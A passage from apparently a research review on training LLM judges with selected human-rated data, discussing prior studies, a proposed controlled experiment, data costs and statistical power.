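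The closest test is by Hu and colleagues, who selected GPT-4 evaluations by difficulty to fine-tune a judge. They compared how well a model predicts an evaluation with and without the instruction that produced it, and counted a case as difficult if the instruction helped little. With random selection, the judge did best with 800 cases. When they selected difficult cases but excluded the most extreme ones, it kept improving up to 3,200. On a combined scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible result, the judge trained on the selected difficult cases scored 0.410, compared with 0.401 for one trained on all the data.

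The difference is small, and Hu and colleagues chose the amount of data using the same benchmarks they report the result on. Difficulty is also different from disagreement with people, because a case can be easy for a judge and still get a score that no human rater gave it.

Carefully selected fine-tuning data could work no better for judges than random data. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models that answer questions, choosing the training pairs either at random or by the model's uncertainty and estimated preferences. The second method took about 20 times as long and brought little or no consistent gain, though it prevented some severe failures in one weak model. The labels came from AI, and writing answers is a different task from scoring them, so the result may not carry over to judges.

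A direct experiment would train copies of one judge on equally large sets of human-rated texts:

- texts chosen at random;
- random texts with the same mix of human scores as the targeted set;
- disagreements chosen by size alone, mixed with agreed cases;
- disagreements chosen by diagnosed cause, with the same share of agreed cases.

If the targeted sets beat the first set but not the second, balancing the scores is enough. If choosing by cause works no better than choosing by size, reading and coding the disagreements does not improve the training data. The judge should also be tested without fine-tuning, once with its scores rescaled and once with some of the rated texts as examples in the prompt, because either method might match fine-tuning at a lower cost.

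A training set of 500 disagreements costs more to build than a random set of 500. If the judge and people differ on a quarter of texts, the evaluator has to collect ratings for about 2,000 texts to find 500 disagreements. Comparing a judge trained on the disagreements with one trained on a random set of 500 shows whether disagreements are more useful per training case. But the evaluator has already paid for ratings of the other 1,500 texts, so the comparison should also include a judge trained on all 2,000. The new blind ratings of the disagreements also add to the cost, and the random sets should get an equal number of new ratings.

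The test needs two random samples of new texts, one from the training tasks and one from tasks left out of training. At least three people should rate every text. The held-out-human baseline from He and colleagues can then show how close each judge comes to an ordinary rater. Correlation and average error should be reported separately, since training can improve one and worsen the other.

Researchers should report a separate result for each criterion, including those the training was not meant to change. In Mukherjee's study, an overall gain would have hidden the loss on completeness. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, and count the texts that the judge scored correctly before training but incorrectly afterwards.

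Detecting small differences between training sets will require a large test and repeated training runs. If exactly one of two judges matches the human score on 15% of texts, a test of 1,000 texts measures the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a three-point gain would be just large enough to detect. Results also vary between training runs. When Janusko and colleagues repeated training with different random starting points, the standard deviation of alpha was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B but reached 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B, so comparing sets with one run each could easily lead to choosing the worse set.
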